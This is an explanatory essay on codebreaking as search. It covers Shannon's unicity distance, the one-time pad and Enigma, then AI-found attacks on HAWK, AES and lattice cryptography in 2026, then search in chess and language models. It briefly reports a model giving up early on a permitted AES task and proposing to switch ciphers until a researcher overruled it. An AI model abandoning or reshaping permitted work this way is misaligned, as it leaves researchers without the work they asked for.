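Both figures are still too high for simple substitution, because short messages don't use the whole key. A passage of 27 letters typically contains about 14 different ones, and keys that differ only in the other 12 decipher it identically. That leaves about 8 × 10¹⁷ keys that decipher the message differently, or 60 bits, and dividing by 2.3 gives about 26 letters. Shannon's more careful calculation gave 27. He reported that in practice the number lies between 20 and 30. With 20 letters, it is usually easy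 to find several solutions, and with 30 there is nearly always just one.

The unicity distance can be used to check claims of secret messages. Shannon mentioned the ciphers that enthusiasts claim to have found in Shakespeare's plays, which they take as evidence that Francis Bacon wrote them. If a proposed key makes sense of a text much longer than the unicity distance, it is probably right. If the text is no longer than that, other keys could produce other messages, and the solver may have read the solution into it.

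A unique solution may still be very hard to find. Computers commonly store each letter in 8 bits, so English text stored this way has a redundancy of about 5.6 bits per letter. This makes the unicity distance for AES-128 about 23 letters. Anyone who intercepts a sentence has enough information to determine the key, but the best known method would take about 2¹²⁶ steps to find it.

Weaker ciphers usually take less work to break when there is more text. A 30-letter message in a substitution cipher has one solution but is too short to give reliable letter counts, while a 500-letter message is easy to solve, even though the key space is the same. Searching a haystack has no equivalent, unless the searcher keeps receiving clues about where the needle is.

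### The one-time pad

In the *one-time pad*, the key is a string of random letters as long as the message, and you use it only once. To encipher a letter, you number the alphabet from 0 to 25, add the key letter to the message letter, and subtract 26 if the sum is over 25. Every possible message of the same length fits some key, however much text an eavesdropper intercepts.

Suppose you intercept QXJVBM. The message is ATTACK if the key is QEQVZC, and DEFEND if the key is NTEROJ. Every other six-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it, and all keys are equally likely.

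There are only about 309 million (26⁶) six-letter keys, and a home computer could try them all in a few seconds. This would produce every six-letter string, including every six-letter word, with nothing to show which one the sender wrote. If you thought ATTACK was three times as likely as DEFEND before the search, you should still think so afterwards.

Shannon defined a cipher as having *perfect secrecy* if intercepting the ciphertext leaves the probability of every message unchanged. He proved that this requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. The key space can be tiny if there are few possible messages. For example, to send "yes" or "no", two people can toss a coin in advance to decide whether A means yes and B means no, or the other way round. This cipher has only two keys, but no codebreaker can do better than guess.

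The one-time pad is worse for a searcher than a needle in a haystack. Unlike the burglar at the silent safe, who knows he has the right combination when the door opens, the codebreaker can't tell when a guess is right. In Newell and Simon's terms, the codebreaker can generate candidates but has no test. More intelligence doesn't help, because the ciphertext contains no information about the message except its length.

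The drawback of a one-time pad is that the sender and receiver must exchange in advance a key as long as all the text they will ever send. People have been tempted to reuse a pad, but then the codebreaker can subtract one ciphertext from the other. The key cancels out, leaving the difference between two ordinary messages, which has plenty of structure. Using a passage from a book as the key fails for a similar reason. Shannon noted that codebreakers can usually solve such ciphers because both the message and the key are redundant.

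### What the analogy describes

A cipher's designer tries to make codebreaking a search for a needle in a haystack. Shannon wrote that a system that could be solved only by trying complete keys would be extremely safe, and he recommended two ways to get closer to this. *Diffusion* spreads the regularities of the language over long stretches of ciphertext, so that counting letters reveals little. *Confusion* makes the relation between the key and any remaining regularities as complicated as possible. Modern ciphers do both. If you change a single bit of an AES key, about half the bits of the output change, so a key that is almost right looks as bad as any other wrong key.

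Nobody has proved that AES is a needle-in-a-haystack problem. Its formula is public, so an attacker can study it for shortcuts as well as test keys. A proof that no shortcut exists would also show that one-way functions exist. Cryptographers trust AES because many capable people have looked for a shortcut and found only the fourfold saving. Shannon warned that designers had often made systems that resisted every known method, until someone invented a new one.

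The designer also has to leave some structure in the cipher, because the intended receiver must be able to read the message quickly. Enigma's reflector conveniently let operators encipher and decipher with the same settings. It also prevented any letter from enciphering to itself, which helped the British place their cribs. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Introduction to Cryptanalysis* says the most powerful attacks have come from unexpected angles. One of its examples is engineers who exploited small variations in how long a device takes to encrypt, which aren't part of the cipher's mathematical description.

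The codebreaker's skill is in finding structure in the haystack, so the number of keys is a poor measure of the achievement. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, someone who finds the full key of a newspaper cryptogram scores 88 bits, while the people who broke a day's Enigma settings score 67. Dividing by effort would widen the gap, because the cryptogram takes one person an hour. Enigma was hard because its structure was difficult to find, since the loops in a crib are much less obvious than the frequency of the letter E.

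Turing's reasoning reduced Enigma to about a million settings, which the bombe then searched by brute force. Faster machines let the codebreakers stop reasoning sooner and leave more settings to the search. When there were few bombes, Turing's section first ruled out some rotor arrangements with a laborious paper method he had invented. The section gave up the method in September 1943, once there were enough bombes.

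### The cryptographer and the physicist

In his 1948 report, Turing listed five fields that a thinking machine without a body might usefully work on: games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought cryptography might be the most rewarding. He saw "a remarkably close parallel" between the cryptographer's problems and the physicist's. The enciphering system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the keys for a day or a message to important constants the physicist must determine. But a machine dealing in separate symbols could handle cryptography easily, while physics would be harder.

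Turing's own work on the naval Enigma fits the comparison. The navy's operators disguised the starting position for each message by a procedure that the British didn't know. Turing studied about 100 messages from May 1937 whose starting positions the Poles had already found, and he worked out the procedure before the end of 1939. Working it out was like inferring a law from observations, while finding each day's rotor and plugboard settings was more like measuring a constant.

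The comparison between codebreaking and science fails because the laws of nature, unlike ciphers, weren't designed to be hard to discover. The textbook chapter *Cryptanalysis* describes cryptography as a contest between the designer of a system and an opponent. Shannon treated it as a game in which the designer chooses a cipher and the codebreaker, knowing the choice, chooses a method of attack. The designer should pick the cipher for which the best attack takes the most work. Shannon remarked that this was unusual, since people in most fields look for problems that are easy to solve.

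Codebreaking also differs from measuring something fixed, such as the charge of the electron, because the cipher's designer can respond to the codebreaker. The Germans introduced two more rotors in December 1938, added plugboard cables the next month and abandoned the procedure that the Polish machine relied on in May 1940. In 1942 they added a fourth rotor to the Enigmas of their Atlantic submarines, and Turing's old section could not read that traffic for most of the year.

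Physical laws also tend to have features that good ciphers lack. An almost correct AES key gives no clue to the correct one. In physics, small changes usually have small effects, as Ashby pointed out, so a nearly correct theory makes nearly correct predictions. Newton's theory of gravity is wrong in detail but predicts the motion of most planets very accurately, and astronomers could use the small error in its prediction of Mercury's orbit as a clue to a better theory.

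In other ways the codebreaker has an easier task than the physicist. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system and only the key is secret. The formula for AES is published, for example, so a codebreaker attacking it already has the equivalent of the laws of physics. The codebreaker also knows that a solution exists, because the receiver has it, and can usually recognise it by the readable text it produces. Bored operators can help too, by sending the same report every evening. Physicists get no such help. They don't know in advance whether a simple law exists, and a theory that fits all the evidence so far may still be wrong.

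Failing to break AES is weak evidence that a mind would also get stuck in physics, because AES, unlike physics, was designed to leave no clues. Breaking an old cipher such as Enigma is better evidence of scientific ability, because science also requires finding regularities that nobody has pointed out. The comparison is still imperfect, since a codebreaker can check a guess in minutes, while a physicist may have to wait years for an experiment.

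## What AI systems found when set to break ciphers in 2026

In 2026 AI systems found structure that human experts had missed in several ciphers, but by early December nobody had published a practical AI-made attack on any widely used cipher at full strength. Most of the results come from Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and has an interest in showing what they can do, so it matters how far outsiders could check the results. The simplest way to compare them is by how many bits each one took off the work an attack requires.

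### A symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a *digital signature scheme*, a way to sign a message with a secret key so that anyone can check the signature with a public one. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026, after two years of expert review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced it to the third round of a competition for new signature standards.

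Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports a better attack found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected organisations. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a reduction of 26 bits, or a factor of 67 million. At a billion steps a second, recovering a key would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years.

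The attack depends on a symmetry. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and recovering a HAWK key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Any grid on paper looks the same after a half turn, so that symmetry doesn't help an attacker. A square grid also looks the same after a quarter turn, which most grids don't. According to The Hacker News (2026), the mathematicians Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an extra symmetry like this would reduce the attacker's problem to a lattice with about half as many dimensions. They said this did not affect HAWK at the time because nobody knew of such a symmetry in its lattice, but Mythos Preview later found one.

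Halving the dimensions helps so much because the effort grows exponentially with their number. If a problem in d dimensions takes 2ᵈ steps, one in d/2 dimensions takes only the square root of that. Grover's method saves a similar amount on a blind search but needs a quantum computer, whereas the HAWK attack runs on an ordinary one. Exact halving would have brought HAWK-256 down to 32 bits, so the actual figure of 38 includes some extra work.

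HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a target for codebreakers. The versions they proposed for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, remain impractical to attack because the computation required still grows exponentially with the size of the key. But HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its old strength, and it would then lose much of the efficiency that made it attractive.

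Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. An attacker would have needed 67 million times as many machines to get the same 26 bits from hardware. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another copy also looking into it made it work. A single copy might have dropped the idea for good.

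Van Gent and Pulles deserve much of the credit, since they had reduced the problem to a definite question about HAWK's lattice. Answering it did not require a new branch of mathematics. That makes the result less impressive as mathematics but more worrying for designers, because the published literature probably contains other attacks that nobody has had time to finish.

### Eight to ten bits off a weakened AES

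AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds of the same operations. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the cipher's safety margin. In theory, they could already break seven rounds in fewer steps than trying every key would take. Mythos Preview made the best earlier attack of its type, from 2013, 200 to 800 times faster, or about 8 to 10 bits.

Both the old attack and the new one are *meet-in-the-middle* attacks, which save time by using more memory. Suppose someone encrypts a message twice with DES, using two different 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys would take 2¹¹² attempts. But an attacker who knows one message and its ciphertext can encrypt the message with every first key, store the 2⁵⁶ results in a table, and then decrypt the ciphertext with every second key until a result appears in the table. This takes at most 2⁵⁷ steps but requires a very large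 table. The attack on seven-round AES is much more complicated but also uses memory to save time.

At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to guess a value with 256 possibilities and look up each guess in the table. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker no longer needs to guess. Turing had got around the Enigma plugboard in much the same way, using loops to find something that didn't depend on it. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings to make up for this. The exact gain depends on how you count the running time.

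The attack still takes about 2⁸⁹ steps, and it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with a single key. A billion machines, each encrypting a billion messages a second, would need about 1.3 million years to encrypt that many. The attack also fails against the full ten rounds, so the AES that people use is as strong as before.

At first, it was hard to get the model to try. Its early runs ended with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. Hundreds of capable people had already looked, so this was a sensible heuristic, but it ruled out every option at once. The researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas, and found some for attacking six rounds of the cipher.

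The researcher next asked for an attack on seven rounds and sent only three more substantive messages, none of which contained any mathematics. In them, the researcher told the model to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, to stay with AES when it proposed switching to another cipher, and to aim for difficult findings. Three days after the last message, the model produced the idea for the Möbius Bridge. It finished the attack a few days later, after a billion tokens (word fragments) of output in all. This attack also cost about $100,000.

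The human contribution was small, but this run would have ended with no result without it. People chose the cipher, the number of rounds and the standard of success, and they overruled the model when it proposed changing the problem.

Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Anthropic's researchers, who were not cryptographers, spent several hundred hours learning enough to judge the model's claims, and two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The attack takes 2⁸⁹ steps, which is too many to run, so a reader has to follow the whole argument about why it would work and how long it would take. The HAWK attack was far easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

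### The less studied the cipher, the bigger the saving

Anthropic also gave preliminary results for other ciphers. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA), an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found an attack on the same number of rounds that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent.

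| Target | Best earlier attack | Mythos Preview's attack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2⁹⁷ to 2⁹⁹ steps | 2⁸⁹ steps | 8 to 10 bits |
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ steps | 2³⁸ steps | 26 bits |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages | Under 2³⁰ messages | Nearly 70 bits |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages | Practical | Not published |

The LEA figure counts messages instead of steps, so it isn't strictly comparable with the first two. Still, the savings are largest for the ciphers people had studied least. The model saved the fewest bits on AES, which most of the world's cryptographers have studied for a quarter of a century, though that result may well have been the hardest to find. A large saving may therefore reflect how little work earlier researchers had done as much as it reflects the model's ability.

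The model improved attacks on three other well-known designs, the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, by less than a factor of ten each. (A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint.) Anthropic described the July attacks on HAWK and AES as the strongest it had found, so readers saw the best of a larger number of attempts. The company did not publish a full list of ciphers that the model tried and failed to weaken.

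CryptanalysisBench could help fill that gap. Anthropic built this set of test problems with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. It contains many ciphers in a standard form, so other people can test any model on them, count failures as well as successes, and compare models over time. Anthropic writes that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

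These attacks all targeted the mathematics of a cipher, where a weakness affects every program that uses it, even one written correctly. Mythos Preview had already found errors in several widely used cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data. Such errors are easier to repair because programmers can correct the code without changing the cipher, but they can endanger users immediately.

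### Factoring an 896-bit number

RSA, one of the most common ways to protect data on the internet, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In September 2026 researchers factored an 896-bit RSA number with Claude's help, but they did not find a faster method of factoring, so the result saved no bits by the measure used for HAWK.

The best method known for ordinary computers, the *number field sieve*, already exploits a lot of structure. It looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. For example, 91 = 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For large numbers, the sieve builds these squares from many smaller pieces that it finds separately, which takes far less work than testing one prime after another.

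The work the sieve requires grows more slowly than exponentially, but still fast. By the usual formula, a 2,048-bit number, the size that banks and websites commonly use, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. A new factoring record therefore doesn't bring anyone much closer to breaking RSA in practice. A better method could, so the July results are more significant for security than the September one, even though the September researchers worked on the full problem and not a weakened version.

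### A quantum attack on structured lattices

On 30 November, after a weekend of rumours that an AI company had broken RSA, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results produced by unreleased Claude models. The main paper is about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two NIST standards for protecting data from future quantum computers. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use ML-KEM.

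Both standards rely on a problem called *learning with errors*, in which you have to find secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. For example, you might learn that 3x + 5y leaves a remainder of about 14 when divided by 17, although the true remainder could be 13 or 15. If the equations were exact, school algebra would give you x and y. But combining equations also combines their errors, and with hundreds of unknowns the errors soon become too large for you to work out the answer this way.

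For 512 unknowns, the equations would need a table of 512 × 512, or 262,144, coefficients. ML-KEM saves space by using *structured lattices*. It divides the table into blocks of 256 rows, and each row repeats the one before it, shifted by one place, with a change of sign for the number that wraps around. One row determines the whole block, so 1,024 numbers are enough to describe the table. This makes the system much faster, but an attacker might be able to use the regularity. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical earlier attacks ignored this regularity and treated structured lattices as no easier to attack than others.

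Claude's attack exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as roughly n to the power of log n, where n is the size of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This growth, called *quasi-polynomial*, is slightly faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than exponential.

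At the sizes people use, however, the attack is much slower than the old ones. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old method takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²).

| Block size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 1,024 | 512 bits | 1,600 bits |
| 4,096 | 2,048 bits | 2,304 bits |
| 16,384 | 8,192 bits | 3,136 bits |

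The new method becomes the faster of the two at a block size of about 4,800, where either would take around 2²⁴⁰⁰ steps. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, not by enlarging them. Adding blocks also increases the number of steps the new attack needs.

News reports disagreed about whether 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number, counts the qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) or the operations the attack needs. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that the attack needs a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, while Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) gave a 302-digit number of operations. The review group confirmed in its statement that the number counts operations. The group gave no figure for qubits, and you can't infer one from the number of operations,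 because a machine with few qubits can carry out many operations one after another.

The review group wrote that, even on assumptions that favour the attacker, breaking the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, or 2²⁶⁶. A quantum computer could break RSA with vastly fewer operations, so the group recommended that organisations continue to replace RSA with the new standards.

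The result is hard to check by experiment because nobody has a suitable quantum computer, as Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. But according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic published the main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This makes an error in the reasoning much less likely. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, and a proof about very large blocks doesn't show how much computation blocks of 256 would take. The review group had to estimate that separately, with help from AI models.

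### More confidence in unstructured lattices

The other three papers made Anthropic more confident in *unstructured lattices*, whose tables of coefficients have no repeating pattern. Systems based on them are slower and need larger keys. The company also reported finding no better attack on them, with or without a quantum computer, and no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. The review group considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers.

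A failed attack should reassure you more if it was likely to succeed against a system with a weakness. If you think there is a 10% chance that a system has a serious undiscovered weakness, and a search like Anthropic's would find it half the time, the search's failure should lower your estimate to about 5%. If the search would find it only one time in twenty, your estimate should hardly change. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, so the review group asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

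The group said that some of the findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, so the new papers offer more than failed attacks as evidence. Anthropic was more cautious about structured lattices. In its announcement, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company called the attack "a limited signal" that people could find weaknesses in them later. It still considered ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key systems available.

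Another result had also cast doubt on structured lattices. In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a widely accepted conjecture that every method for solving a certain kind of satisfiability problem takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. In these problems, each rule involves at most three yes-or-no choices. The manager's roster is an example if no rule names more than three employees. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model's method takes fewer steps, though still too many to settle whether P equals NP. OpenAI had checked the proof in Lean, but outside experts had only begun to examine it.

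By the end of November, the review group was calling OpenAI's result a refutation and mentioned that researchers had used it to attack structured lattices with ordinary computers. Those attacks take slightly less than exponential time, and the group did not suggest that they threaten any system in use. But they show that a hardness result can stop being good evidence when somebody refutes the conjecture behind it. Many proofs that other problems are hard assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and researchers will have to revisit them if the refutation holds up.

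### Cryptographers' judgements

The cryptographers who commented on the lattice attack largely agreed that it has no practical effect at present. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that it matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. He also thought that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because nothing else would increase trust in it. Yael Tauman Kalai, another MIT researcher and a member of the review group, said that nothing had changed for practical security. But Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* also quotes her saying that cryptographers should "think very hard" about their assumptions.

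Scott Aaronson was more worried. He told NPR that the finding could point to a weakness that later technology will exploit, given how quickly AI systems are making discoveries in mathematics, and he called this a time of "enormous volatility" for cryptography. The review group's statement partly supports him. The group expects improvements to the attack in the near future, but left open whether they would reduce the computation needed at the sizes in use. A method that starts above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps can improve enormously and still be useless. The larger risk is probably that someone uses the same structure in a different way.

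Nobody has broken 2,048-bit RSA, Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, but some of the concern came from rumours that someone had. Elon Musk had written that several people had told him an AI company had done it. Speaking hypothetically, Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan, also a member of the review group, told Metz that a practical attack on RSA would be "very, very serious". The applied cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen the papers in advance, called the research very significant and blamed Anthropic for letting the rumours spread.

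Researchers have also broken candidate standards late in the process before. In its post on the HAWK attack, Anthropic gives the example of SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum systems, which researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. That attack was much more damaging than the one on HAWK. The AI results stand out for how little expert knowledge and money they took. Anthropic spent about $100,000 and had no lattice specialist, yet found an attack on HAWK that two years of expert review had not.

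If AI systems are good at finding overlooked structure, public-key systems such as RSA and ML-KEM are more exposed than ciphers like AES. The designer of a cipher like AES can keep mixing the data until no useful regularity is left, as long as someone with the key can undo each step. A public-key system must let anyone encrypt a message but only the owner of the secret key decrypt it. Designers know only a few kinds of mathematical problem that make this possible, and all of them are highly structured. The 2026 results fit this pattern, but there are too few to establish it.

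The review group recommended combining systems based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and making each one easy to replace. NIST had already chosen HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. Ryan advised organisations that already use the new standards to change nothing for now, because a hasty replacement could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the US National Security Agency in urging those still relying on older encryption to move quickly to post-quantum systems.

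## How much today's AI systems search, and what that predicts

Claude's attacks on HAWK and AES came out of long runs in which the model proposed ideas, tested them and dropped most of them. That is search by any definition, but it is only one of three places where an AI system can search:

- In training, a program looks for good values of the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input.
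- Inside a single pass, meaning one run of an input through the network, the network may work out where several options lead before it produces any output.
- Around the model, a program (or the model itself, writing at length) can generate many candidates and keep those that pass a test.

A system that doesn't compare alternatives when it answers is using a *learned policy*, like a chess master who sees the right move at once.

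### Training as a search over weights

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million weights to judge chess moves in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). If each weight had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power 270 million possible networks, a number with 81 million digits, but training took only 10 million steps.

Training could be that quick because each step used 4,096 examples to work out which way to change every weight, as if each dial on a safe showed "higher" or "lower". This is a form of hill climbing, and it counts as a search because it has a space, moves and a measure of success, even though there is only ever one candidate, which keeps changing.

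### Go and chess with and without a tree

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is winning. The program combines this network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It follows one line of play, uses the network to evaluate the position at the end, and updates its estimates of the moves that led there. After repeating this many times, it usually plays the move it has examined most. With this search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move it rated highest, had 3,055. That gap implies that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

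Ruoss and colleagues made the same comparison for two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, allowing each 400 rounds of tree search per move.

| Program | Network alone | With tree search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

The Go and chess ratings use different scales, so only the differences are comparable, and even those depend on how long each program searched. Still, search added a great deal in all three cases.

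Search also contributed to the ratings in the first column, because these networks are trained to predict which moves the tree search will favor. Each round of training therefore puts some of the search's results into the learned policy, and a better policy makes the next search more effective.

Ruoss and colleagues' network got its knowledge from Stockfish's searches. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for a twentieth of a second. They then trained the network to predict the resulting 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken one computer 8,864 days to produce. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Memorisation can't explain its performance, because it solved 95.4% of the test puzzles and only 1.33% of their starting positions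 were in the training data.

The network chooses a move by rating every legal move, typically about 30, and picking the best. This is a search one move deep, although people often describe this result as chess without search. The network does not explicitly search the opponent's replies.

*Stop Regressing* (2024), published soon afterwards, found that a better training method let such a network solve as many of the same 10,000 puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 rounds of search. But Ruoss and colleagues' network came within 0.2 percentage points of AlphaZero on puzzles and still finished 171 Elo points behind it in their tournament. Puzzle and game results can differ because a puzzle has one clearly winning line, while a game requires dozens of good decisions, and one bad one can lose it.

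The best chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both with search. So a learned policy alone can contain enough chess knowledge to beat nearly everyone, and search adds the last several hundred rating points.

### Looking ahead inside one pass

A network that plays well in a single pass might be using many rules of thumb, or it might be working out what will happen next. To find out which, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't.

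In the first experiment, the researchers changed a detail of each position, such as where one piece stood, so that the best move was different. They then copied the internal values for a single square from the changed position into the network's processing of the original. If this makes the network's answer worse, that square held information the network needed. Copying the square where the player's *following* move would land had an effect large enough, in a middle layer, to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the next most sensitive square would have cut it only to about 37%.

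They also found a part of the network that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple program that read the network's internal values could identify the player's following move with 92% accuracy.

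This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least in hard positions. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues showed that the network represents the *best* continuation, whereas a searcher would also consider continuations it rejects. They also used only puzzles that the network solved.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at failures of the same network. They worked out which move it would have played if it had stopped after each layer. Its playing strength barely improves through the middle layers, then rises from 1,082 to 2,268 Elo over the last four. But they found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move and the final output didn't. Many of these were forced checkmates.

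The network's look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. It failed because its last layers are biased toward safe moves, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values away from this bias, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela's network also produces a separate estimate of who is winning. In 97% of the failures, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose, so trying both moves and comparing the estimates would have picked the correct one. This helps explain why even a little tree search adds so much, since a network can evaluate a move more accurately from the position that follows it.

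A newer Leela network seems to evaluate several moves at the same time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features contribute to each candidate move and found that the computations for different moves run largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8% and just ahead of another queen move at 26.1%. Lin and colleagues traced the failure to favor the checkmate to the network overrating one pawn's importance to the defense.

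This network meets the stricter definition of search, which requires a system to produce several candidates and reject some. But it has a fixed number of layers, so it can't spend longer on a hard position than on an easy one.

The evidence for language models is more mixed. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) trained models on problems that require planning several steps ahead, with feedback only on the final goal and without letting them write out the steps. The models discovered deeper plans than earlier work had suggested, but fell well short of the 15 or more steps that even small models can learn when training starts with easy cases. So models can plan further ahead in a single pass than they learn to through ordinary training.

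A model can also have information about what comes later in a text without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for where in a text models store a plan for what they will write. Most of them had such information at the line break, but it didn't affect what they wrote next, which depended on the last word instead. This was true of every Qwen3 model tested, up to 32 billion weights, and every Llama 3 model, up to 70 billion.

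### Search around a language model

Language models can get past the limit of a single pass by writing. A *reasoning model* produces a long chain of thought before it answers, and each new word fragment takes another pass, which can build on everything written so far. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives the example of a model looking for the largest zero of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120. The model recalls a theorem that limits the whole-number candidates to 32. It tries 1, −1 and then 2, and gets 52, 198 and 0. It then uses the zero at 2 to factor the expression and finds the other two zeros, −12 and 5, so the answer is 5.

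This is heuristic search much as Newell and Simon described it, but written out in words. The model recalls a theorem that narrows the possibilities, tries a few of them, and uses a success to turn the problem into an easier one. It learned in training which theorem to recall, so search alone doesn't explain the result. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in such reasoning to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. As with AlphaGo Zero, successful searches then improve the policy that guides later ones.

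Writing out the search doesn't always work. According to the April 2026 study that gave the ratings for Stockfish and Leela, no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. A chess program can follow thousands of lines without losing track of a piece, which is much harder to do in prose.

Another approach is to have a separate program run the search. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to propose changes to a piece of code, runs the results, and builds on the ones that score well. It improved a 56-year-old result on multiplying matrices and found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres. Its variations come from a model trained on a great deal of code, whereas Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms varied at random.

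Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *optimize_anything* to anything that can be written as text, including prompts, drawings and the designs of whole AI agents. Besides a score, their test program can return diagnostics such as error messages, timings, pictures, or separate scores for different aspects of the result. They ran the same search with and without these diagnostics.

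| Task | Measure | With diagnostics | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a prompt | Trials needed to reach a score of 0.80 | 100 | About 600 |
| Improving a prompt | Final test score | 86.3 | 82.5 |
| Packing 26 circles into a square | Share of the best score | 100% | 94% |
| Programs for graphics chips | At least 10% faster than the standard version | 32.3% | 12.9% |

In the prompt task, the diagnostics were separate scores for each aspect, much like the clicks of Simon's safe. They made the search about six times faster, a saving of 2.6 bits, which is far less than the 56 bits that the clicks save the burglar. But the contrast in feedback is also less extreme in the prompt task, because even a single overall score shows whether a change was an improvement, and a failed try on the silent safe doesn't.

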